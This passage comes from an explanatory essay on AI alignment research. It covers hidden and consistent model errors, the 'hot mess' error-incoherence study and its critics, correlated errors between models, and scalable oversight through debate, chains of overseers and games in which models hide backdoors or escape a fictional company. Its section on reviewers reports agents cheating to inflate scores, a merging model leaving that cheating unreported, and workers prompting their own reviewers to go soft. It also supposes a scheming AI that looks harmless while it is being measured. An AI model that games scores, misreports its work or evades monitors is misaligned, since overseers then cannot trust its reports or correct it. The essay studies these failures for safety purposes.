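| Collect good data and labels for the tasks it needs to build more capable models, where these are fairly easy to check | Hard-to-check safety research, except where it resembles ordinary machine-learning work |
| Make AIs extremely good at improving easily measured scores, and let that make up for weaknesses elsewhere | Harder-to-check safety work, which would not benefit at all |
| Use scalable oversight, meaning AI help for human judges, on tasks where people mostly agree about what is good | Much of safety research, so that handing it over to AIs would still be unsafe |
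| Find general methods that carry good behaviour over from one kind of task to another | Scheming, although this route might otherwise solve most or all of the problem |

Only the fourth route would extend to the work that worries Wentworth, and it relies on a kind of transfer that has so far been unreliable in experiments. A company that succeeds by either of the first two routes will have a better product and faster research, so it will have less commercial reason to keep working on the problem. Greenblatt concludes that commercial incentives may help a good deal but won't solve the problem, because they give companies little reason to make AIs good at confusing conceptual work that nobody can check.

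Competition can even favour models with more hidden errors. After training, the model in the first example makes 8 visible errors and 18 hidden ones per 1,000 outputs. Suppose a rival's model makes 12 visible errors and 6 hidden ones. The rival's model is better, with 18 total errors against 26, but a customer who counts only the errors they can see will buy the worse one. Over time, customers would select for models with few visible errors, as graders do with outputs.

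Companies may also start training models on customers' real projects. Training could then remove errors that no grader could catch at delivery because they only come to light weeks later. Greenblatt worries that it would also reward cheating that nobody ever notices, and so teach models to make bad work look good for longer. He thinks developers will ultimately have to build tests of very open-ended, hard-to-check work and train models on them. Those tests will be difficult to build, and training on them will favor any errors that the scoring fails to penalize.

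## Whether capable models fail at random or in a consistent direction

A model may repeat a mistake on every attempt if graders always overlook it, but other mistakes appear on only some attempts. A model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, even though the only difference is the random sampling of its words.

Asking a model the same question several times exposes random mistakes but not consistent ones. Suppose one model has a 20% chance of getting any question wrong, and another always gets the same 20% of questions wrong. Both score about 80%. If a user asks each question five times and takes the majority answer, the first model's error rate drops to 6% or less, and all five attempts fail on about one question in 3,000. The second model's error rate stays at 20%, and on each question it misses, it gives the same wrong answer all five times.

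The pattern of errors also affects what kind of danger to expect. A system that competently pursues a wrong goal should keep failing in the same direction, because its goal stays the same. Random failures are more like industrial accidents. The error-elimination view concludes that as models become more capable, the failures that remain are mainly goal-directed. If that is right, their errors should become more consistent.

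### The hot mess hypothesis

In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities tend to be less coherent, meaning that their behavior serves a single well-defined goal less consistently. He called this the hot mess theory. People, for example, seem to be the most intelligent animals, but they want incompatible things and undermine their own plans. He therefore questioned the assumption, made in many accounts of AI catastrophe, that a superintelligent system would be extremely coherent.

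He tested his hypothesis with 14 acquaintances who had all done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and organisations. Others, who didn't know the hypothesis, ranked the whole list by intelligence or by coherence. The entities that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence within each of three groups: living creatures, organisations and AI models.

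Sohl-Dickstein presented this as a pilot study. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, and may have judged some clever entities incoherent only because they did not understand those entities' plans. He also pointed out that a less coherent entity can still be more effective. If one system has ten times the ability of another but applies it half as coherently, it is five times as effective.

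### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, was one of the team. They ran models on the same tasks many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. *Variance* measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. *Error incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

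error incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the correct answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a bias of 10 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 100 and its error incoherence is 0%. A model that alternates between 90 and 110 is right on average, but its variance is 100, so it has the same mean squared error and an error incoherence of 100%.

For programming tasks, the team counted how often the model's code passed each automated test. If it passes a test in 27 of 30 runs, the error is 0.1, with 0.01 from squared bias and 0.09 from variance, so the error incoherence is 90%. If it passes in only 3 of 30 runs, the error is 0.9, with 0.81 from squared bias and 0.09 from variance, so the error incoherence is 10%. For a single test, error incoherence equals the pass rate, so as a model gets better at the test, its remaining errors become more incoherent. For a whole benchmark,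 error incoherence depends on how the failures are spread over the tests.

A rise in error incoherence can thus accompany a large improvement, as in this invented example:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Better model | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 50% |

The better model has a tenth of the older model's error, and its answers vary less. Its error incoherence is higher only because its bias has shrunk faster than its variance.

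### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included two multiple-choice tests (MMLU, on general knowledge, and GPQA, on harder science), 500 software repairs, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts at each. For the multiple-choice tests, they used ten different sets of sample questions in the prompt and ran each three times. They also had the leading models assign a probability to every option, so that a model could divide probability among the options instead of picking one answer.

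The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, and this held for every model and task. On questions that made the models reason for longer, accuracy was lower and both bias and variance were higher, but variance grew faster. In an extreme case, which the team chose for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected, so a tester who asked only once would have learned very little about its next answer.

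Difficulty might explain this result, since harder questions take longer. The team therefore compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were much more incoherent. This comparison does not rule out one reader's suggestion that the questions themselves might be responsible. On many of them, perhaps only one answer has a short plausible argument in its favour, while several have long ones. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers, whichever model made them.

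Giving models a larger reasoning budget made them more accurate and, for every model except Sonnet 4, made their errors slightly less incoherent. Hägele and colleagues think a larger budget may help models go back and correct themselves. But the effect on incoherence was small compared with the difference between attempts that happened to run long and those that happened to run short.

*Drift* could help explain why length matters. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examines agents from 11 model families and finds that on many tasks, successful attempts follow similar sequences of steps. An agent that can do the task can still drift from this sequence through small random choices, and these deviations build up gradually, so they have more time to accumulate in a longer task. On tasks that an agent always fails, its steps vary less from run to run because it consistently goes the wrong way.

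*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* offers the related explanation that agents lose track of instructions they read much earlier. It separates this from failing to look for information and from misjudging what matters. To tell them apart, the essay proposes repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision and checking whether the agent still fails, but it reports no results.

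### Larger models

The effect of model size was less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long one Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models were more accurate overall, but their errors became less incoherent on the easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions, so it made up a growing share of the remaining error there. Google's Gemma 3 models showed the same trend on the hardest MMLU questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

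The team also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, as a toy version of a goal-seeking system. The networks learned to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. In this experiment a network always takes the same step from the same position, so the variance is between starting points, not repeated attempts.

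The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As the theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the invented example, averaging ten attempts would cut the better model's variance from 0.005 to 0.0005 and its total error from 0.01 to 0.0055. The older model's error would fall only from 0.10 to 0.091, because nearly all of it is bias.

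An agent that acts in the world usually can't average over several attempts, because a single attempt may do irreversible damage, such as deleting the database it manages.

### The critics and the reply

Hägele and colleagues suggested that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. For example, a model trying to run a nuclear power plant might get distracted by French poetry and let the plant melt down. If so, they argued, researchers should worry relatively more about training models towards badly chosen goals.

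In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the forum writer RobertM criticised both the paper's evidence and its conclusion. He accepted that the study could have honestly reported a link between incoherence and task length. But the original abstract emphasised that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", and he thought most comparisons by size showed no change or the opposite. For the Gemma 3 models, error incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. The rising slopes for Qwen3 looked like noise to him.

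He also objected to the word "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is muddled and ineffective. By the study's definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent, while a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is extremely incoherent even though it rarely makes errors. RobertM thought the second model could still pursue goals that conflict with people's interests. A commenter added that the best strategy in many games is to randomise. An expert player who did so would show high variance without being confused.

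RobertM objected that the toy experiment counts inability as bias. A small network that gets stuck before it reaches the lowest point adds to the bias just as a wrong goal would, even though it isn't aiming at a different point. When larger networks stop getting stuck, their bias falls and their error incoherence rises, but that doesn't show whether a capable system would have the wrong goal. RobertM considered the result almost worthless as evidence about superintelligence. He thought the conclusions about future alignment would be unjustified even if the results by size had been clearer.

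One of the study's authors replied that they agreed with some of this. They said "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. They revised the text to use "error incoherence" and toned down the claims about safety. The abstract originally said that models become more incoherent the longer they reason and now says that their failures do, though the ICLR conference's listing for *The Hot Mess of AI* still has the old version. The revised blog post also states that the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence is inconsistent.

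In a longer reply, an author still defended the main argument, saying that two of three settings showed a clear positive link between intelligence and incoherence. But those two were the opinion survey and the toy networks. The third setting, real language models, provides much stronger evidence about advanced AI, and its results were mixed. The author also expected measured trends to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. Trends in total error have often held over a wide range of model sizes, but this study found no steady trend in error incoherence to extrapolate.

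A commenter on RobertM's post made a better case that the measurement is relevant. A highly capable system with a wrong objective would know how to pursue it and have little reason to act randomly, so its failures should be more consistent than those of a system that merely makes mistakes. High error incoherence is therefore some evidence against a wrong goal, though the commenter called it extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI. RobertM replied that a scheming AI could look friendly and "incoherent" for as long as anyone was measuring it. The measurement would then capture its random errors but not the failure it was planning.

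### Errors that repeat

Newer systems still show random variation. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents repeated the same 50 tasks, and the share of tasks with varying outcomes ranged from 18% for GPT-Sol to 46% for Sonnet. In a larger set, Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. The share of tasks with varying outcomes is itself unstable, since Sonnet's was 25% in a separate round of 87 tasks.

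In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score this kind of consistency separately from accuracy. If *p* is an agent's success rate on a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They tested 15 models released over about two years and found that large gains in capability brought only small gains in overall reliability, which includes consistency as well as how well agents cope with changed conditions and predict their own failures.

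Other experiments found that consistent errors do not become less common as models get larger. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models on science and trivia questions. They called an error *self-consistent* if the model's standard answer and 15 further samples were all the same wrong answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

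The two studies mostly cover different kinds of question, which may be why this result seems to contradict the hot mess theory. A model that has learned something false will probably repeat it, while a model reasoning through many steps has many chances to make a mistake. Hägele and colleagues also found that, on easy questions, variance makes up a smaller share of the error in larger models.

Self-consistent errors are much harder to detect by asking again. Tan and colleagues tested a method that flags an answer if repeated samples disagree. Given one wrong and one correct answer, the method would pick out the wrong one 82% to 92% of the time if the error was inconsistent, but only 36% to 54% if it was self-consistent. Guessing would achieve 50%. A second model can help because different models often make different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent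 errors of Qwen2.5 14B.

Consistent errors can persist even when a model has nearly mastered a task. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on school mathematics problems, using about 100,000 versions of each problem with different names and numbers. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. For example, it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Taking a majority vote over many attempts removed random errors, and the remaining failures were even more concentrated on particular inputs.

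An error like this comes from repeating a faulty calculation, not from pursuing a wrong goal. We would therefore expect consistent errors from a model with a gap in its knowledge as well as from one pursuing a wrong goal.

Concentrated failures help testers who know the right answers. Kim and colleagues found inputs that often caused failures, sampled them more heavily, and corrected for this in their estimate of the failure rate. In the best case, they needed 156 times fewer model runs to get the same precision. They needed an answer key to identify which inputs to sample more heavily.

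### At and beyond the capability frontier

How much a model's results vary also depends on how hard the task is for that model. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) gave three sizes of Qwen3.5 a logic puzzle where the goal is to satisfy as many conditions as possible, and changed its difficulty by using between 10 and 100,000 variables. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a strong conventional program scores 1, results varied most between attempts when a model scored about 0.5. They varied little on trivial puzzles, because every attempt succeeded, and on hopeless ones, because every attempt failed in much the same way.

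Runs of the same agent can differ widely on harder work. Eight runs on one open-ended programming problem scored between 68.3 and 100.0, and using more computing power did not close the gap. Cai and colleagues expect this variation to continue with better models, because people will move on to harder research. That is premise M1 of the moving-frontier view, and it implies that accident-like failures will persist near the capability frontier.

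Their result also limits how far Hägele and colleagues' findings extend. Failures may become more varied as tasks approach the limit of a model's ability, then more uniform again once tasks are far beyond it. If users give a model work well past its limit, its attempts could agree closely and all be wrong.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs of four models. Agents that took nearly the same steps on each attempt at a task were right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% when their steps varied a lot. Consistency was therefore a useful sign of success overall, but on the hard tasks, 52 of the 61 cases with consistent steps were marked wrong. In about 70% of those 52, the agent had actually settled on a wrong answer.

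### Work without an answer key

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, much of the error that remains in better models on long tasks looks accidental, which counts against the idea that all of it must come from the coherent pursuit of a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues could measure this only because they used tasks with known answers, such as multiple-choice questions and programs with tests. They did not measure undetected error on work that nobody can check.

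They also believed that the training behind these results had rewarded roughly the right thing, and they expect a different pattern when training rewards the wrong thing. They divide bias into two parts: the gap between what the model does and what training rewards, and the gap between what training rewards and what developers intend. A more capable model should have less variance and a smaller first gap, but neither improvement corrects a badly chosen reward, so the second gap could come to account for most of the error.

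This would happen if graders kept missing the same mistakes (premise M3). If a flaw in the grader added 0.02 to the squared bias of the better model in the invented example, that model's total error would rise from 0.01 to 0.03, and its error incoherence would fall from 50% to 17%. Averaging any number of attempts would still leave an error of at least 0.025.

A lab can measure variance, but not bias, without knowing the right answer. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues converted each written answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far the answers lay from their average. The answers usually varied more when the models had reasoned for longer, but this spread does not show how many were bad.

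If a question has only one right answer, the total error across a model's attempts is at least as large as their variance, but it can be large even when the attempts agree, because they can all be wrong in the same way. Open-ended work often has several good answers, so attempts can differ without any being wrong. The company in the faulty safety test could have asked its model for ten test designs instead of one. If all ten had looked for the same trace of planted misbehaviour, the company would have become more confident in a flawed design. If they had differed, it would still have needed a way to tell which, if any, would work on a model that had learned to misbehave in ordinary training.

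## Whether AI reviewers can keep up

A company with ten different test designs could ask another AI to choose among them. Better models are better at reviewing as well as research, so AI may improve checking as fast as people make the work harder. This is the best reply to the moving-frontier view. Someone who makes it accepts that people give better models harder tasks, but denies premise M2, that the verification frontier falls behind. The reply's success depends largely on whether AI reviewers tend to miss the same errors as the models they review, as premise M4 claims.

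### More labour for checking

In an online debate about aligning superintelligence, one participant argued that as AI systems do more work, they will also put more labour into evaluating it. In this view, people would have to align only the first system in a chain, which need not be much smarter than they are or do much more work than they can evaluate. That system would oversee a slightly more capable successor, which would oversee the next one, so no overseer would have to oversee a system far more capable than itself. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* is more cautious. It recommends using huge amounts of supervised AI labour to prepare for handing safety work over to AIs, but warns that rushing the handover would be very risky.

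The argument is convincing about volume, because AI reviewers can read fifty times as much output as a year ago and people can't. Where the only obstacle is the cost of expert time, cheap AI labour should greatly expand what can be verified.

It is less convincing about difficulty. In the invented model that placed the AI, the checker and the task on one scale, raising all three from 4 to 7 left the share of tasks with an undetected error at 25%. A checker that keeps pace stops the problem from growing, but to shrink it, checking has to improve faster than the work gets harder. If the checker reached 9 while the AI and the task stayed at 7, the share would fall to 6%.

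A critic in the same debate pointed out that alignment can be lost at each step in a chain of overseers. If it has a 98% chance of surviving each handover, it has an 82% chance of surviving ten and a 36% chance of surviving fifty. The critic also doubted that success at one level prepares an overseer for the next. For example, a method for catching models that invent facts may not help much with models that flatter their users.

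The defender replied that each step is small, and that the main question is whether the first system would scheme. But an honest first system could still be sloppy. If it overlooks some kind of flaw in alignment research, it may approve a successor that overlooks it too, and this weakness could reach the end of the chain even if no system has a hidden goal.

### Decomposition and debate

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim of scalable oversight research as designing procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. In an early experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues had people work on difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. The pairs did substantially better than either the people or the chatbot alone, so even a flawed assistant can help someone who treats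 it with some suspicion.

*Task decomposition* divides a judgement that is too hard for one person into smaller ones. A person reviewing a long safety report might have one AI check each calculation, another read the code and a third test whether the conclusions follow. The person would then judge their short answers. In a related method, *recursive reward modelling*, developers train models to predict human preferences and use feedback from these models to train others. The newly trained models then help people supervise still more capable ones.

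Reviewing work in separate parts is effective when the whole is sound as long as every part is. But the safety test's flaw was an unstated assumption that planted misbehaviour resembles natural misbehaviour. A reviewer assigned to the code or the calculations would have had no reason to question that assumption.

In *debate*, the method that the twelve OpenAI models had to reproduce, a second AI wins by defeating the proposal, so it has a reason to look for such gaps. It might object that the test only detects a trace of the planting. Researchers who would never have thought of this objection could still understand it. They couldn't find out whether it was true, but they would know not to rely on the test. This works only if the second AI thinks of the objection.

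Another weakness is the *obfuscated argument*, a long chain of plausible steps containing an error that neither debater can find. The opponent may suspect that the conclusion is wrong, but it can't show the judge which step fails. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites theoretical work on the conditions under which debate stays reliable despite such arguments. A sloppy model could produce one by accident, though researchers usually imagine a dishonest debater building one on purpose.

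### Games between unequal players

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how a checker's chances of success depend on the gap in ability between it and the model it checks. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A model with a 400-point lead should win about ten out of eleven votes.

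| Game | What the overseen side does | What the checker does | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two debaters argue for opposite answers | Picks the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | One player secretly eliminates the others | The other players try to identify the culprit | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests | Decides whether the program has a hidden fault | 10.0% |
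| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | Tries to prevent the escape | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate would be right half the time by guessing, while random play almost never wins the other games, so Debate's much higher success rate is not directly comparable with theirs. Success generally falls as the capability gap grows, and in Debate it approaches 50%.

These are rough estimates. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart, so the figures for a 400-point gap come from extending fitted lines beyond the data. The models also date from early 2025 or earlier.

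The trends are more encouraging than the success rates. In Debate and Wargames, stronger checkers did better, while stronger opponents gained almost nothing. In Mafia, ability helped both sides, but it helped detection more than deception. Attackers gained more only in Backdoor Code, because stronger models more often managed to produce a working backdoor. The working backdoors they wrote were no harder to detect. If producers and checkers improved together, these trends would favour the checker in three of the four games.

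In every game, Engels and colleagues told the opponents to deceive the checker or make it fail. An honest but careless model does not try to hide its mistakes, so a checker might catch them more easily. But training can leave a model making mostly mistakes that graders overlook, and those could be as hard to find as a deliberate backdoor.

Engels and colleagues also worked out when a chain of overseers is better than a single one. In a simple version of their model, skill at the game rises by one point for every point of general ability, on both sides. Let *G* be the gap between the first overseer and the final system, *n* the number of equal steps, and *A* the checker's advantage over an opponent of the same general ability. The probability that every step succeeds is

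[1 + 10^((*G*/*n* − *A*)/400)]^(−*n*).

For a gap of 800 points, the formula gives:

| Checker's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% |
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% |

A chain helps a lot when checking is much easier than evading the check, and hurts slightly when the two are equally hard. Machine-checked proof is an extreme case of easy checking. Greenblatt expects that in confusing conceptual work, judging an answer may be almost as hard as producing one, which would put alignment research nearer the top of the table.

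Even the better rows may be too optimistic, because the formula multiplies the probabilities for the separate steps as if they were independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other, which could make errors worse or better. If all the overseers have the same blind spot, one error can pass every step.

### What a shared blind spot does to review

Suppose each AI reviewer misses 20% of errors. If they miss errors independently, two reviewers together miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. Now suppose instead that 10% of all errors are invisible to every reviewer. Each reviewer also misses one in nine of the remaining errors, which is another 10% of all errors, so each still misses 20% in total.

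| Number of reviewers | Errors missed if reviewers are independent | Errors missed if 10% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

If the reviewers share a blind spot, a second reviewer helps, a third adds little, and adding more can't bring the figure below 10%.

The company could easily overlook this. It might estimate the number of remaining errors the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by catching two samples and seeing how far they overlap. In one example, there are 1,000 errors, and neither reviewer can see 100 of them. Each reviewer finds 800 errors, including 711 that both find. The second reviewer has therefore found 89% of the errors the first one found. If the company assumes the second reviewer also found 89% of all errors, it will estimate that there are about 900 in total. Together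 the reviewers have found 889, so the company concludes that about 11 are left. In fact 111 are left, because the 100 that neither reviewer can see don't affect the overlap.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers in two sets of multiple-choice results. One covered 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the other 71 models and about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In the second set, the figures were 60% and 33%.

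Models from the same company agreed more often. Two models' wrong answers also matched more often the more accurate the models were, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues then used one model's answers to grade the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. A weaker overseer in a chain could therefore reject its successor's good work as well as approve bad work.

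The 60% figure applies only when both models are wrong, so it is not the share of errors that a second model would miss. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong, and both are wrong on 8%. If they agree on 60% of those, they give the same wrong answer on 4.8% of all questions. Comparing their answers would therefore miss 24% of the first model's errors. Different models can still be useful checks on each other, as Tan and colleagues found.

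Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common, so raw agreement is misleading. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

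where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. It is zero if the models agree no more than independent ones would, and it rises as their mistakes overlap.

Nine models then judged written answers from 39 others, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. Similar models also tended to be more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. With accuracy held constant, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges and was generally lower for the larger ones. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, but on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

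Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of about the same accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions explained little of this trend, but faulty answer keys may explain more of it. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake, and such questions make up a growing share of the apparent errors as models improve. All the models date from before February 2025, so the results cannot show whether the trend has continued.

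The same study found that a weak supervisor can improve a stronger model, which is somewhat encouraging for scalable oversight. Small models trained for particular tasks supplied the labels for training larger ones. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to about 82.5%, above the small models' accuracy of about 79%. The larger models gained most where they and the small models had made different mistakes, so shared errors limit how much this training can help.

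In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 exam questions. For a model that fails 40% of the questions, those 160 are only about 3% of its errors. If a later model failed 5% of the questions and still missed all 160, they would be more than a quarter of its errors. But later models may have solved many of them, and the answer key may be wrong for some.

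### If capability removes individual errors first

Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, builds this possibility into a model of the market for expert services such as law and auditing. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, divides AI errors into individual ones and common ones that come from shared training data and design. He then assumes that capability removes individual errors faster. The share of errors that an AI reviewer catches is

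*θ* × (1 − *ξκ*).

Here *θ* is the share of errors the reviewer would catch if it had no blind spots in common with the producer, *κ* is the share of errors that are common, and *ξ* measures, from 0 to 1, how much the reviewer and producer rely on the same underlying model.

To see what the assumption implies, suppose an older model makes 100 errors per 1,000 tasks, of which 60 are common. A newer model makes 38 on the same tasks, of which 30 are common. Individual errors have fallen by 80% and common ones by half. With *θ* at 80%, the results are:

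| Overlap between reviewer and producer (*ξ*) | Older model: share caught | Undetected | Newer model: share caught | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20 | 80% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 44 | 48% | 20 |
| 1 | 32% | 68 | 17% | 32 |

Review becomes less effective wherever there is some overlap, but undetected errors still fall by more than half, so Bauer's assumption does not by itself imply that better models produce more undetected errors. It does make M1 more harmful, because when people use the better model for harder work, review will stop a smaller share of the new errors.

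The assumption also needs better evidence. Bauer starts his calculations with 60% of errors common to all reviewers, a rough figure he takes from Kim, Garg and colleagues. But their figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, and the share of errors that every reviewer would miss could be much smaller. Their finding that accurate models agree more often fits the assumption but doesn't show which errors disappeared first.

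Bauer recommends requiring reviewers and producers to have different providers, training data and underlying models. In his formula this works better than improving the reviewer, because even perfect reviewer quality (*θ*) can't make up for complete overlap with the producer. He concedes that his argument would fail if different models made independent errors. He doubts that they do, and cites a 2026 audit of 18 models from six families that found hidden dependence between them. The argument also doesn't apply where checking is mechanical, as with formal proof.

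### Judging safety proposals

Exam questions are a poor substitute for the work that worries Wentworth. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested directly whether models can judge AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

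Even the experts often disagreed. Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers' preferences agreed 53% of the time before discussion. The figure rose to 68% after discussion, counting only scores that researchers felt strongly confident about. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues also required the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that another researcher's scores would favour the same proposal in 77% of them.

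The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the strongest models at general agentic work, scored close to 50%. Almost no model's score was clearly different from guessing.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from luck. The benchmark cannot rank the models reliably, but it gives no sign that their judgement of safety research has improved along with their other abilities.

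A reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The reader estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and could not search the web. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 may have paid too much attention to how closely each one addressed that question. Baig and colleagues think future models could match people.

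The researchers' preferences also serve as the ground truth, so a model with better judgement would lose points when it disagreed with them. The benchmark keeps only pairs on which researchers mostly agreed, which leaves out the proposals that are hardest to judge. It is sensible to replace human reviewers only once AI is better than they are at everything the job requires. On this evidence, models do not yet meet that condition for choosing safety research, and this kind of test could not show when they surpass people.

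### Reviewers at work

In a Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt says he often had a second copy of Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 review the first copy's work. On fairly straightforward tasks, the reviewer gave a reasonable picture of the work if he told it to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions. He eventually combined reviewers, checklists and fresh AI workers into a system that mostly stopped the models from leaving tasks unfinished, but it made the work slower and more bloated.

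On harder projects, the write-ups often misled the reviewers. A worker's account of its own success sometimes convinced a reviewer even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Workers that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to a softer review. The reviewers' ratings could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheated looked better despite achieving less.

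In one case, Greenblatt had several agents work separately on improving a numerical score, then asked another model to describe and merge their approaches. One agent had cheated blatantly, which made its score look much better. The merging model did not clearly report this, and Greenblatt wasted time combining and tuning the results. When he asked about cheating, the model immediately confirmed it.

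That reviewer had noticed the problem but failed to report it, so better training or better questions might have fixed the omission. According to premise E3, developers can be expected to remove this kind of sloppiness. A blind spot is harder to fix because asking the reviewer directly would not help.

Missing steps are especially likely to escape notice. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a moral scenario, a model's verdict and its reasoning. In most cases, the researchers had altered the reasoning by leaving out an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants noticed 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the inventions, but only 39% of the omissions. Participants also reported an error in 16% of the unaltered cases, so some of the 39% were probably false alarms.

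The 2026 revision of the study reports the same pattern for six models. They caught 70% to 94% of contradictions, 50% to 88% of inventions and 30% to 68% of omissions. Omissions were also the most common fault when Park and colleagues examined the models' unaltered reasoning.

The AI reviewer caught 31% of omissions when given a general prompt and 79% when the prompt described the possible kinds of error, with no more false alarms. Asking specifically about omissions raised the figure to 90%, but the reviewer then also objected to half of the sound reasoning.

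The study used planted errors in moral judgements about pictures, and readers may have found some of the missing steps too obvious to state. Still, the flaw in the faulty safety test is also an omission, and a reviewer that looked for missing assumptions might well point it out. If the reviewer raised similar objections to half of all sound tests, the company would need another way to decide which objections to take seriously.

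### Why shared errors can still vary

Hägele and colleagues found that errors on long tasks vary a great deal from one attempt to the next. This is compatible with the finding that different models make the same mistakes, because the first result comes from comparing attempts by the same model and the second from comparing different models.

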